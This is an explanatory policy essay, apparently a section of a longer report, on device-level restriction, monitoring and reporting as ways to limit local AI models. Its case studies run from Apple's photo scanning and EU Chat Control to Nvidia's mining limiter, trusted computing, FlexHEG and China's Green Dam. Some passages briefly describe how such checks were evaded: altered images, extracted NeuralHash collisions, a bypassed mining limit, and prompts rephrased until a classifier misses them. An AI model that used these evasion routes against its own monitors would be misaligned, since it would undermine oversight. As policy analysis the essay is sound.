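A computer that found a forbidden model could refuse to load it (restriction), record the finding for an employer or a police officer to read later (monitoring), or notify a company or the state (reporting).

| Design | Where the information goes | Who sets the list of forbidden things | What the owner can know or refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction | Nowhere | The manufacturer, perhaps under a legal duty | Notices the refusal, but may not learn the exact rule |
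| Monitoring | Into a record on the device | Whoever controls the software, such as an employer, a parent or the state | May be able to read the record or remove the software |
| Reporting | To a company or the state | The company or the state, often in secret | May never learn that the device sent a report |

The three designs can share most of their software. Each may use client-side scanning, which checks files or messages on the user's device against a list or with a classifier (a program that sorts content into categories). Once a program can recognise a forbidden file, a fairly small update could make it report the file too.

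Some restrictions need no scanning. Plan A proposes redesigning consumer chips so that they cannot train AI. These chips would not need to collect any information about their owners, but they would block all training, including a student's harmless experiment.

### Apple's two plans for the iPhone

In August 2021, Apple announced one system that would warn children about nude pictures and another that would report adults for storing child abuse images (Apple, *Expanded Protections for Children*, 2021).

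The first system worked in Apple's Messages app, on children's accounts where parents had switched it on. A classifier on the phone checked pictures the child received or was about to send. If a picture seemed sexually explicit, the phone blurred it and asked whether the child wanted to continue. The restriction was mild, because the child could still say yes.

For children under 13, parents could also ask for a notification. The phone would warn the child first and send the notification, without the picture, only if the child went ahead. Apple (2021), in a separate review of the system's security, says the feature never reported anything to Apple or the police. If the classifier wrongly flagged a picture, an older child would open it and see that it was harmless.

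New America's *A Technical Explainer on Apple’s Concerning Privacy Changes* criticized even this limited reporting, warning that the feature might flag the messages of LGBTQ+ children more often and that notifications could reveal their sexuality to abusive parents. This objection applies much more to the notifications than to the blurring.

### How the photo matching would have worked

The second system was designed to find copies of abuse images that child safety organisations already knew about. It covered only photos that the owner was uploading to iCloud Photos, Apple's online storage service. It would have worked in six steps:

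1. Child safety organisations turn known abuse images into hashes. Apple's method, NeuralHash, gives a picture the same hash even if someone has slightly cropped or resized it. Apple keeps only the hashes that organisations under at least two different governments have supplied.
2. Apple encrypts the list and includes it in the iPhone's operating system, so that owners cannot read it.
3. Before the phone uploads a photo, it compares the photo's hash with the list. A technique called private set intersection keeps the result secret from the phone.
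4. The phone uploads the photo with a "safety voucher", an encrypted package that contains the result and a low-resolution copy of the picture.
5. Apple's servers can open the vouchers of matching photos only if the account has enough matches. The initial threshold was 30. Each matching voucher supplies part of a key, and too few parts reveal nothing. The phone also adds some fake vouchers so that Apple cannot count the matches below the threshold.
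6. Once an account passes the threshold, the servers check the low-resolution copies with a second, independent hash. An Apple employee then looks at them. If they show abuse, Apple closes the account and reports it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which works with the police.

Apple tested NeuralHash on 100 million ordinary photos and found three false matches. To be safe, it assumed an error rate of one in a million, about 33 times the rate it measured. At that rate, someone with 100,000 photos would have 0.1 false matches on average, so reaching the threshold of 30 by chance would be almost impossible if the errors were independent. Apple promised that fewer than one account in a trillion would pass the threshold by mistake each year.

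Owners could have avoided the system by switching off iCloud Photos. They could also have compared a code for their phone's list with one that Apple published, to check that everyone had the same list. But they could not have found out which images were on the list or whether any of their own photos had matched.

### Who controls the list?

In October 2021, fourteen security researchers published *Bugs in our Pockets*, a long criticism of client-side scanning (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021). They accepted that Apple had put some of the best people in the field to work on its scanning system, but concluded that the system was still neither secure nor trustworthy.

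Their main objection is that only policy would keep the system from searching for other things. A government that wanted to find dissidents could order Apple to add pictures of protest leaders to the list. Apple could also lower the threshold of 30 and start scanning photos that the owner never meant to upload.

Apple had answers to some of these objections. Its two-government rule meant that no country could add an image on its own, and Apple's reviewers would notice if a matching picture did not show abuse. Apple also promised to refuse requests to extend the list. Abelson and colleagues reply that governments can cooperate, and ask what Apple would do if Russia and Belarus submitted a list together. They point out that Apple had already moved its Chinese users' data to data centres controlled by a state-owned company and removed an opposition voting app in Russia.

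Apple's safeguards would probably have worked well against a dishonest employee or a child safety organisation that secretly added images. They were much weaker against a government that could openly order Apple to change the system as a condition of selling phones.

Abelson and colleagues also doubt that scanning would catch people who try to avoid it. In one experiment they cite, researchers could make 99.9% of the images they tested escape detection with barely visible changes. Other people extracted an early version of NeuralHash from existing iPhones in about two weeks, and within 48 hours of its publication they had made harmless pictures match. Apple's second hash, which it kept on its servers, was a defence against such false matches.

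People can avoid a scanner built into one app by switching to another app. If the scanner is part of the operating system, it has access to everything on the device, and an attacker who takes control of it may be able to copy files or turn on the microphone. The same tradeoff would apply to a check for AI models, since many different programs can run the same weights.

Another objection is that once every phone contains a scanner, searching one more person costs almost nothing. Wiretaps, by contrast, cost American investigators an average of $119,000 each in 2020, which discourages them from listening to people without a good reason.

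Abelson and colleagues say that their analysis holds no matter whom the system notifies, even if it only shows the owner a warning. Their argument is convincing about security, because a scanner that sends no reports can still contain bugs or receive a harmful update. It is less convincing about privacy, since a phone that blurs a picture without reporting it has not revealed the picture to the police, even if a later version could.

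### Which design survived?

Apple paused the photo matching in September 2021 after public protests. It dropped the plan in December 2022, according to iClarified's *Apple Abandons Planned 'Backdoor' for iPhone* (2022). In a letter of August 2023, which Pitz reprints in full in *Apple begründet Aus für automatischen Foto-Scan*, Apple explained that it could not find a practical way to build the system without endangering its users' security and privacy. Apple also asked, much as critics had two years earlier, how users could be sure that nobody had changed such a tool to look for political or religious activity.

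Apple kept the warnings and extended them. By the time of the letter, they were on by default for all children's accounts, covered videos as well as pictures, and worked in several other parts of the phone. Adults could use a similar filter. Apple dropped the system that could report the phone's owner and kept the one that did all its checking on the phone. This is one company's decision, and Apple sells its phones partly on privacy, but it suggests that people accept blocking much more readily than reporting.

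The UK government plans to require this kind of filter by law, to stop anyone under 18 from taking, viewing or sending nude images on a device (*UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws*, 2026). The block would cover the camera and third-party apps. *UK will force Apple and Google to block nude images for kids* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government decided to legislate because Apple's and Google's voluntary changes had not gone far enough by the end of a three-month deadline. The government has not said when it will introduce the bill.

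The announcement does not call for reports to the police, but adults could remove the default filter only by proving their age. A block with exceptions therefore has to identify the people who qualify for them, even if it never reports what anyone does. A block on AI models that exempted security researchers would have to identify those researchers.

### The European Union's scanning proposal

The European Union has been arguing about scanning since 2022, when the European Commission proposed a law against child sexual abuse that critics call "Chat Control". The original proposal covered end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. A company that cannot read a message on its servers would have to check it on the user's device, so the proposal could have made client-side scanning compulsory.

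The law has since become much narrower. In November 2025, the Council, which represents the member states' governments, dropped the explicit duty to scan all private messages. Critics quoted in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) feared that companies would still be pressured to scan "voluntarily". By late November 2026, negotiators had provisionally excluded end-to-end encrypted content altogether, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026).

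Temporary EU rules let companies scan messages that are not end-to-end encrypted, and in July 2026 the EU extended those rules until 3 April 2028. The negotiators disagree about what should replace them. Meister (2026), in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*, reported in June that the Council wanted to let services scan all their users, while the European Parliament wanted to require scanning, but only of suspects. Parliament still insisted in late November that a judge approve each search, according to Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*.

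The member states' representatives were due to discuss a new negotiating position on 2 December, and the next round of talks is planned for 8 December. The campaigner Breyer (2026) reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 scientists called on the EU to give up indiscriminate scanning on the eve of the 2 December meeting.

If encrypted messages stay outside the law's scope, companies can scan the rest on their own servers, and phones don't have to inspect anything. The EU has therefore moved away from monitoring on users' devices, at least for now. The equivalent for AI would be to check prompts sent to hosted models and leave offline use alone.

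### Why photocopiers refuse banknotes

In early 2002, the security researcher Markus Kuhn found that a Xerox colour copier would not copy banknotes. He traced this to a pattern of five small circles that appears all over the 10-euro note. He called the pattern the EURion constellation, because it looked like the constellation Orion and EUR is the code for the euro. Central banks had been putting such circles on their notes since about 1996, often as part of the decoration, such as the heads of musical notes on one British £20 note.

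With home computers and scanners, counterfeiters no longer needed a copier. In May 2000, the central bank heads of the G10, a group of rich countries, approved work on a second system. BIS's *Central banks and technology industry join to combat banknote counterfeiting* announced it in March 2004 as the Counterfeit Deterrence System. It stops computers and imaging tools from capturing or reproducing protected notes.

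By then, users had come across it in Photoshop CS, a version of Adobe's image editor that refused to open pictures of banknotes. Tests by the researcher Steven Murdoch and others showed that the software recognised a digital watermark, a signal hidden in the note's design, rather than the five circles.

The central banks decide which notes are protected, and manufacturers build the detector into their products. Route Fifty's *Federal Reserve fights digital counterfeiters* (2004) reports that the banks gave the software to the industry for free. A spokeswoman for the US Federal Reserve would not say how many companies used it, because of confidentiality agreements. When journalists began asking questions in January 2004, the central banks' anti-counterfeiting group, CBCDG, faxed its members prepared answers (CBCDG, 2004). A confidential draft, CBCDG's *Basic statement about companies deploying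 CDS*, says that all major inkjet printer makers were cooperating voluntarily and that the measures did not violate consumers' privacy.

The privacy claim is plausible, since a scanner can reject a banknote without telling anyone about it. But the central banks supplied the detector to companies like Adobe as finished code that owners could not easily inspect, so owners had to trust that it did nothing else.

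It is hard to tell how much counterfeiting the system has prevented. People found ways around the check in Photoshop within days of the first news reports. But Currency News reports that 35 central banks have extended their contract for the watermark to the end of 2029, so they presumably think it is worth having. The system may deter a teenager with a home printer, though a counterfeiter with professional equipment can avoid it.

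Abelson and colleagues mention banknote software as a good example of a system with a limited purpose. The limit isn't perfect, because a company can add the five circles to any document it wants to protect without asking copier makers. In December 2025, for example, data breach victims in the United States received compensation cheques printed with the pattern. Still, in more than twenty years the technology does not seem to have become a general search of what people scan.

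### Printers that identify themselves

Many colour laser printers also print tiny, almost invisible yellow dots on each page. The dots encode the printer's serial number and often the date and time. They don't block printing, but investigators who find a forged document can read the serial number and try to trace the printer's buyer through sales records.

The dots do not fit neatly into any of the three designs. The printer doesn't inspect the page or send a message, but the page carries information about the owner. The dots also appear on every colour page, so they can identify someone who prints an anonymous political leaflet as easily as a counterfeiter. The banknote check affects only people who try to copy money, and nobody else learns that they tried.

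AI developers put hidden marks in their models' output for a similar purpose. But people who run a model locally can often remove the marks, whereas most people cannot change a printer's software.

### Could a computer recognise forbidden weights?

The banknote system works partly because a central bank designs the note and adds the watermark before anyone can copy it. A counterfeiter also needs a copy that looks like the original, while someone who wants to use a forbidden model only needs it to work, even if the file looks different.

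A computer could easily recognise an exact copy of a model by its hash, with almost no false alarms. But like a hosting platform, it would have trouble recognising altered copies and models trained to imitate the original. Checking for similar weights would catch more of the altered copies, but it might also block lawful models from the same family.

Apple's threshold would do little to prevent false alarms in a search for forbidden models. Apple could wait for several matches because the people it was looking for tended to have large collections of images. The owner of a forbidden model may have only one copy, so the computer would have to act on a single match.

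PC owners can also replace their software much more easily than copier owners can. A model that one program blocks may load in another, and an old computer would not have the check. A government could require hardware that runs only approved software, but that would control much more than AI.

Recognising a forbidden use is harder still. Security researchers and criminals ask many of the same questions about a flaw in a web browser, and a classifier on a PC would have as much difficulty telling them apart as the safeguards that hindered Hugging Face's investigation. Just to match those safeguards, it would have to read the owner's prompts and the model's answers, so the device would be watching its owner closely even if it never reported what it read.

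### Nvidia's attempt to slow down miners

In 2021, Nvidia tried to restrict one kind of calculation on a graphics card without knowing much about the card's owner. People were buying many gaming cards to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that paid them for running a particular calculation, and gamers could not find enough cards in shops. Nvidia's *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (2021) announced that the new RTX 3060's driver, the software that operates the card, would detect Ethereum mining and cut its speed by about half. Nvidia also offered miners a separate line of cards.

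Nvidia's RTX 3060 graphics card could limit Ethereum mining without reporting its owner. The mining was fairly easy to detect because everyone who mined Ethereum had to do the same kind of calculation. According to ITPro's *Nvidia's RTX 3060 GPU will self-throttle if used for crypto mining*, the limiter did not affect other kinds of mining. It also applied only to the new card, not to cards people already owned.

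AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* warned that a mining limit in the driver was fragile because one altered driver could remove it from every card. Nvidia said that a secure link between the driver, the chip and the card's built-in software would prevent this. But the company soon released a test version of the driver that removed the limit in some cases. TechRadar's *Did Nvidia just unlock RTX 3060 cryptomining by mistake?* quotes Nvidia's explanation that it had included internal code by accident. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but people could still get copies from other websites.

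Nvidia could not recall the driver that lacked the limit, just as a developer cannot recall published weights. Instead, it changed the cards it shipped from mid-May 2021 so that they would not accept the older drivers, as AnandTech's *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle* explains. Cards already in people's homes could keep using the driver without the limit.

Nvidia only wanted to make the cards less attractive to miners, so it did not need to stop every one of them. A government could use a similar limit to make large-scale AI work on gaming cards slower and less convenient, but it could not rely on that limit if a single unrestricted card might help someone kill thousands of people.

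AI would also be harder to single out than mining. Running a model mostly means multiplying large tables of numbers, and the calculations look much the same whether the model is writing malware or a poem. Games use AI too, for example to sharpen the picture. Nvidia's approach could therefore limit AI calculations broadly, but it would not identify the harmful ones.

### A million false alarms

Even an accurate classifier makes many mistakes when it checks a huge number of people and very few of them are guilty. Suppose a government scans a billion devices, 10,000 of which belong to offenders. The scanner detects 90% of the offenders and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It then finds 9,000 offenders and flags about a million innocent people. The share of flags that are right is:

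9,000 ÷ (9,000 + 999,990) = 0.9%

More than 99 of every 100 people the scanner reports have done nothing wrong. The table shows how much better the scanner would have to be.

| False alarm rate | Innocent people flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 million | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 100,000 | 8% |
| 0.001% | 10,000 | 47% |
| 0.0001% | 1,000 | 90% |

A scanner that looks for exact copies of known files can have a very low error rate. At Apple's promised rate of one wrongly flagged account in a trillion per year, a billion accounts would produce about one false alarm every thousand years. Judging whether a conversation about chemistry is dangerous is much harder, and a classifier that does this is unlikely to have an error rate nearly as low.

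The example also assumes that each device is checked only once. If someone sends a local model 50 prompts a day and the classifier wrongly flags one prompt in a thousand, that person will trigger a false alarm about every 20 days, so nearly every regular user would eventually be listed as a suspect.

Human reviewers could remove most of the mistakes. At ten minutes each, reviewing the million flags in the first example would take about 170,000 hours, or roughly a year for 90 full-time staff. A government could afford that, but the reviewers would have to read private material from a million innocent people and would probably miss some of the 9,000 offenders.

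False alarms do less harm if the device blocks requests without reporting them. An innocent user can rephrase the question or use another model, and no police officer reads the conversation. But an attacker can also keep rephrasing in private until something gets past the classifier. A provider of hosted AI might notice hundreds of such attempts and close the account. A home device would have to report its owner to offer the same protection.

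## What would computers that prove what they run make possible?

A block on forbidden models is weak on a PC because the owner can install software that lacks the block. Trusted computing techniques make such a block much harder to remove. With secure boot, a computer only starts software that has an approved signature. With remote attestation, it sends another party cryptographic proof of which software it is running. Hundreds of millions of PCs already have the necessary security chip, although most proposals to control AI through hardware are about data centres.

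### How a computer proves what it is running

Most recent PCs have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip or part of a chip that stores secret keys and a record of how the computer started. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, describe the general method for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. On a PC it works roughly like this:

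1. The manufacturer certifies that a secret signing key belongs to a genuine chip. The owner can use the chip but cannot read the key.
2. When the computer starts, a small program that is hard to alter takes a hash of the next program before running it. That program does the same for the one after it, and so on up to the operating system.
3. The chip combines each new hash with the earlier ones.
4. A service that wants proof sends the computer a random number. The chip signs this number together with its final value, so nobody can reuse an old proof.
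5. The computer sends the signed value and a log of what it started. A checking service, called the verifier, confirms the signature, recalculates the value from the log and compares the log with a list of acceptable software.

Microsoft's *Measured boot and host attestation* explains the third step, which makes the record hard to fake:

new value = hash(old value joined to the hash of the next program)

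Software can add to this record but cannot set it to a value of its choice. If someone replaces an early program with a modified one, the final value changes, and no program that starts later can change it back.

The record covers only what other software passes to the chip, which Intel's *Trusted Platform Modules and Measured Boot* (2025) lists as the firmware, the boot loader and the core of the operating system. A chatbot that the owner opens after startup would normally not appear. Proving that no forbidden model was running would require the operating system to measure every program as well, and the verifier would learn much more about the owner.

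With secure boot, according to Microsoft, the PC's firmware checks the signature on each piece of start-up software and hands control to the operating system only if the signatures are good. Nobody outside the computer has to know the result, so secure boot is an endpoint restriction. Remote attestation is a form of endpoint reporting, though the report usually describes the owner's software, not their files or conversations. A computer with attestation but no secure boot will start any software, but after a forbidden change it can no longer produce the proof that a service requires.

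### Where people already use it

Windows 11 officially requires a TPM, a chip that Microsoft says protects encryption keys and passwords from malware and helps businesses check the health of their devices. The requirement does not by itself make a PC report to anyone, but an employer, for example, may demand reports. Microsoft's *Zero Trust and Windows device health* describes a process in which the laptop sends its start-up record to a Microsoft cloud service, which returns a report on the laptop's security features. The employer's rules then determine whether the laptop may connect.

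On Android phones, an app can use Google's Play Integrity service to check whether it is running on a genuine device with approved software. Google examines the evidence and gives the app's developer a short verdict. Banks use such checks to keep their apps off modified phones. Some game companies have similar requirements to stop cheating. Riot Games, for instance, requires players of Valorant on Windows 11 to have a TPM and secure boot switched on. Since every TPM has a unique key, a game company could also use that key to recognise a banned player's machine.

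In data centres that offer confidential computing, the machine's owner proves to the customer what the machine is running. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) reports that in April 2025 Nvidia's version was still an early release that worked within one server but not across several. Game companies use similar technology, but here it lets a customer check on a powerful company, whereas a limit on local AI would use it to let a company or a government check on the owner of a PC.

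### Proving compliance without naming the device

Ordinary attestation can identify the computer. Microsoft's *Explore TPM-trusted attestation* describes a system for company servers in which each machine sends its chip's unique key, which the verifier checks against a list of authorised machines. If home PCs did this, services that shared their records could track a PC across sites.

Direct anonymous attestation avoids this by adding another party, which Birkholz, Newton and colleagues (2024) call the issuer in *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*. The chip first proves to the issuer that it is genuine and receives a credential. Later, when a service asks for proof, the chip signs its start-up record and proves mathematically that it holds a valid credential without revealing it. The service can tell that the record came from one of a large group of genuine chips, but not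 which one. Even the issuer cannot identify the chip from the proof.

The chip can also create a different pseudonym for each service. A website would then recognise a returning device, which helps it limit abuse, but two websites could not tell from their pseudonyms that they were dealing with the same PC.

A government could use this method to check that PCs had a required block without keeping a register of their owners. But the method keeps only the chip anonymous. A service may still recognise someone from an account or internet address, and an unusual combination of software versions could identify their device.

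### Three ways to limit local AI

The most direct approach would be a graphics card that runs only signed workloads, meaning programs and data that some authority has approved. In an online debate about how invasive a long pause would have to be, one participant suggested a similar rule for AI chips that cost over $1,000, which would probably include the RTX 5090. The participant compared it to phones and game consoles, which already run only signed code. Nick Tarleton replied that no law imposes those limits and that people can easily buy unrestricted computers instead. He accepted that the important freedoms would survive if unrestricted ordinary processors stayed on sale. But people can also run models on ordinary processors, more slowly, so this exception would let some forbidden use continue.

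The card could check signatures by itself and report nothing. If the authority signed only programs, an approved program for running models could load forbidden weights, so the card would have to check the weights too. Fine-tuning a model at home would change its weights and break the signature, and the user would have to send the new model to the authority for approval. The authority would therefore see every model that people wanted to build or modify, though not their prompts.

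Such a rule would also affect people who have nothing to do with AI. A graphics card can't detect AI as easily as Nvidia's limiter detected cryptocurrency mining, so it might have to block every unsigned program, including a student's physics simulation.

A second approach would put pressure on the card's owner rather than restrict the card. A government could tell app stores, cloud companies or even internet providers to refuse service to any PC that could not prove it blocked forbidden models. Whoever checked the proof would learn which system the PC was running and, without anonymous attestation, which PC it was. This could work against an AI agent that needs to log in to a bank, but it would do little about offline use, because the owner could keep one approved PC for the internet and run the model on another.

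The third approach is to release a model only to computers that can protect it. Birkholz and colleagues describe a manufacturer that sends a model, or the key to decrypt it, only to devices that pass attestation. The model runs in a protected area that even the device's owner may be unable to access. A developer could use this to offer a powerful model for home use without publishing its weights. Users could keep their prompts on their own machines, as they can with an open-weight model, but they could not copy the model or remove its safeguards.

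This would be a compromise between open weights and hosted AI, and it would give the dissident who fears a provider's records a private option. Its weakness is that the protection must hold on every device. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, note that an attacker may need to compromise only one device to extract a powerful model. People with physical access to such hardware have defeated it before. After one successful attack, the weights could spread like those of any published model.

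| Design | What the owner reveals, and to whom | What it fails to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Secure boot | Nothing | Forbidden models on an approved operating system |
| Signed workloads | New or altered models, to the signing authority | Use on older cards and ordinary processors |
| Services that require attestation | The software and usually the device's identity, to the verifier | Offline use |
| Services that accept anonymous attestation | The software but not the chip's identity, to the verifier | Offline use |
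| Encrypted weights for approved devices | A request for the key, to the developer | Use of weights that are already public |

### Do the proposals for AI chips include home computers?

The most ambitious proposal is flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG). *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a second "guarantee processor" that can inspect all data going in and out of the chip. If anyone tampered with the enclosure, the device would erase its keys and could permanently disable the chip.

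The guarantee processor could prove a narrow claim, such as that a training run stayed below some limit, without revealing anything else about the run. It could also enforce rules, such as making a chip stop working unless it receives a new licence from time to time. Petrie and colleagues call this the only reliable kind of remote off-switch. An owner could block a "stop" command but could not forge a licence.

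They admit that a global system of this kind would have "significant potential for abuse". One safeguard would be to require several major states to approve every rule. Another would be a permanent list of things the chips may always do, which they compare to a bill of rights. Small groups of chips could be exempt, and authorities could sign popular models as safe. But permanent approval is risky because a model's dangers may not become clear until long after its release.

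Petrie and colleagues consider restrictions on small-scale computing largely futile, because determined people could nearly always find some unrestricted hardware. Aarne and Petrie similarly think governments could probably exempt gaming cards. A company or state that secretly bought enough of them for a large training run would probably attract attention. Governments also could not realistically recall the cards people already have, so restricting new ones would barely hinder criminals. At most, Aarne and Petrie suggest a small tax on chips that can run any software or connect to others at high speed, which would give manufacturers a reason to make consumer chips more like game consoles.

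FlexHEG can exempt home computers mainly on the assumption that the most dangerous models would never reach them. Aarne and Petrie accept that criminals could use gaming cards for fine-tuning and inference, but expect them to have no access to powerful models, because FlexHEG would help developers keep the weights secure. If developers published the weights, a gaming card might be all an attacker needed.

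Other designs focus on data centres. Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, call for a three-year research programme costing about $30 million. They would export chips with built-in verification and models that run only on those chips, so buyers could not remove the safeguards. Their plan contains no rule for home PCs. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, want to target developers of frontier AI. High-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, so rules for them need not affect many other users.

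O'Gara and colleagues mention one reason such checks might spread to gaming cards. Some customers have connected large numbers of these cheaper cards to train AI, against Nvidia's terms of service. Nvidia could therefore profit from monitoring how people use them, even if no law required it.

A few proposals deliberately cover consumer hardware. Plan A keeps redesigned consumer chips as a fallback. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised a list of possible measures that includes tracking sales of consumer computing power and making "inference-only" hardware that cannot train AI. An inference-only card would still run any model that fits in its memory, so it would help enforce a ban on training but not a ban on local use.

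### Who controls the computer?

Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, called trusted computing "treacherous computing" in a 2002 essay. He argued that a computer built this way would obey the companies that control its keys instead of its owner. In a 2011 talk, *The Coming War on General Purpose Computation*, the writer Cory Doctorow argued that engineers do not know how to make a computer that runs every program except the ones somebody dislikes, so in practice they build a computer with spyware on it.

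The TPM that Windows 11 requires helps protect an owner's files if a thief takes the laptop, and owners can still run local AI models on Windows 11 without anyone's permission. When Microsoft announced the requirement, the security research site secret.club (2021) warned that it would help protect the PC "against you, its owner", which exaggerates what Windows 11 does today.

The warning fits a limit on local AI much better, because the limit is meant to restrain the owner. Birkholz and colleagues say that in many uses of attestation, owners must not be able to change or extract the keys, because they could then forge proofs. In 2003, Seth Schoen of the digital rights group EFF proposed an "owner override", which would let owners choose what their computers reported. It would have kept most of the protection against malware and given people a way around unfair demands from websites. It would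 also have made attestation useless for enforcing a ban against the owner, so a government that wanted such a ban could not accept it.

Trusted computing also gives a few companies a great deal of power. Nearly all new PCs come with Microsoft's secure boot keys, and the makers of many Linux systems ask Microsoft to sign the program that starts their systems. Many PCs let owners switch secure boot off or add their own keys, but this does not help if a service requires the standard setup. On Android, Google decides which systems pass its checks. GrapheneOS, a version of Android designed for security and privacy, fails the standard device check because Google has not certified it. A government could act through these companies to limit what runs on more than a billion devices without visiting any homes. A later government could block an encrypted messaging app in the same way.

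In 2023, Google proposed bringing attestation to the web with Web Environment Integrity. It would have let websites request a signed statement about a visitor's browser and device, for example to tell people from bots. Critics, including Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, feared that websites would block unusual browsers and operating systems. Google's engineers had considered withholding the statement at random from a small share of visits, so that no website could require it. Google dropped the proposal that November and turned to a narrower version for media inside Android apps.

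Public resistance can therefore stop attestation from spreading, at least when a company needs others to cooperate on a shared standard. The episode is weaker evidence about what would happen if a law required attestation. Google also kept Play Integrity, which does much the same job for phone apps and attracted far less protest.

Any new requirement would also take years to reach most computers. Microsoft counts 1.6 billion active Windows PCs, according to Windows Latest (2026). A Dell executive estimated that about a billion still used Windows 10, as reported in Windows Report's *Windows 10 Still Runs on 1 Billion PCs*. Half of those were too old to upgrade, according to TechSpot's *Nearly a billion PCs are still running Windows 10*. That would be roughly 500 million machines, nearly a third of all Windows PCs, though some of them can't upgrade because of their processors, not because they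 lack a TPM.

Many PCs that cannot prove what they run are too slow to run a good model, but an owner can often put a newer graphics card in an old desktop. Services could refuse all PCs that lack this proof, but that would cut off hundreds of millions of people who have never run a forbidden model.

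## What happened when China required monitoring software on private devices?

China has used much cruder methods than trusted computing to put state-approved software on private devices. In 2009, the government ordered PC makers to supply a web filter with every new computer. In 2017, officials in Xinjiang, a north-western region home to the Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities, ordered phone owners to install an app that searched their files. Neither program looked for AI models, but both show what a government needs besides the software and what can go wrong.

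### Green Dam

On 19 May 2009, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology ordered that every PC sold in mainland China from 1 July come with a program called Green Dam-Youth Escort. The government said the program would protect young people from harmful websites. CECC's *Chinese Government Requires Censorship Software To Accompany Computers Sold After July 1* (2009) reports that the ministry did not publish the order until 9 June, about three weeks before the deadline. People in China had bought nearly 40 million computers in 2008.

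OpenNet Initiative's *China's Green Dam* reports that the order set no penalties for manufacturers and that owners could switch the program off or remove it with a password. The paper predicted that many people would keep it anyway, because users seldom change default settings.

Green Dam both restricted and monitored what people did on their computers. It blocked listed websites and pictures with large areas of skin colour, and it read what people typed in other programs. If someone typed certain references to Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, it closed the program they were using, even a plain text editor. It also recorded every website the user visited. Wolchok, Yao and Halderman wrote in *Analysis of the Green Dam Censorware System* (2009) that the software could optionally report forbidden content to the authorities, but the OpenNet Initiative found no sign that the records left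 the computer.

Green Dam was bad at its official job of blocking pornography. An update in June removed nearly all the pornography filtering but left the political and religious filtering in place, which the OpenNet Initiative thought was probably a mistake. When the testers opened the news site epochtimes.com, Green Dam closed the browser. After that, typing "e" in the address bar could close it again, because the browser suggested the forbidden address.

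The software also made computers much less safe. In less than 12 hours, Wolchok and colleagues found a flaw that let any website take control of a visitor's PC. They found another in how the program read blacklist updates. It downloaded these over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker could have impersonated the update server. The developer fixed the first flaw within days, but the researchers found a new one with the same effect in little more than an hour.

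A government might still prefer this design to a central filter. OpenNet Initiative explains that closely inspecting a whole country's internet traffic at a few points is expensive or slows the network down. A program on each PC uses the owner's processor and can examine much more. The appeal would be greater for offline AI, which sends no traffic for a central filter to inspect.

### Why the government gave up

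The order drew opposition in China and abroad. In online surveys by four popular Chinese websites, more than four in five respondents said they would not use Green Dam or would remove it. Two Chinese academics argued that only computers used by young people needed a filter, and lawyers in Beijing demanded documents about the purchase. Even the state-run newspaper China Daily asked who would decide what to block. Nineteen foreign trade associations asked the ministry to reconsider, according to CECC, and an American company alleged that the developer had copied its code. In a letter summarized by USTR (2009), the US government urged China to revoke the order, citing security flaws, censorship and possible breaches of trade rules.

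On 30 June, the day before the deadline, the ministry postponed the plan. China Daily's *Minister says Green Dam unbound on PC* (2009) reports that in August the minister, Li Yizhong, said consumers could choose whether to install the filter, though schools and internet cafes still had to use it. He called the idea that every new PC would need the filter "a misunderstanding", according to OpenNet Initiative's *China Drops Green Dam Web Filtering System* (2009).

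It is unclear which objection led China to drop the Green Dam requirement. US Embassy Beijing's *China Officially "Uninstalls" Green Dam Internet* (2009) mentions the reaction of industry and the public, and pressure from foreign governments. Manufacturers were divided, since Lenovo and Acer had already complied. A better program might have met less resistance. A Dell manager told the embassy that the government could bring the requirement back and simply handle the publicity more carefully.

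The remaining mandate soon weakened too. A Beijing high school announced in September that it was removing Green Dam from its computers because the filter conflicted with teaching software, according to Internet News' *Another Nail in the Coffin for Green Dam?* (2009). The following July, one of the two developers closed its support office for lack of money. Interfax's *Green Dam's operations status uncertain* reported that more than 20 million users stood to lose support. That would have left nobody to repair a program with deep access to their computers.

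### Jingwang Weishi

On 10 July 2017, a district government in Urumqi, Xinjiang's capital, told all Android phone users in the city to install an app called Jingwang Weishi (roughly "Net Guard"). The district called this "self-surveillance", according to Radio Free Asia's *China Orders Xinjiang's Android Users to Install App That Deletes 'Terrorist' Content* (2017). The app was supposed to find terrorist and "illegal religious" material, and the district threatened to prosecute anyone who refused to delete such material.

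Researchers working for the Open Technology Fund, a US-funded group that supports internet freedom, took apart a version from autumn 2017. It worked as follows:

1. The app searches the phone's shared storage for 19 types of file, mostly video, sound, pictures and text.
2. It calculates a hash of each file and compares it with a list of hashes that it has downloaded from a server.
3. If any files match, it sends their names, sizes and hashes to the server and asks the user to delete them.
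4. It also sends the phone's number and several codes that identify the device, even if nothing matches.

This is a clear example of endpoint reporting. The researchers found no hidden backdoor, and the app searched only while it was open on the screen. But it fetched updates over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the same network could have tampered with them.

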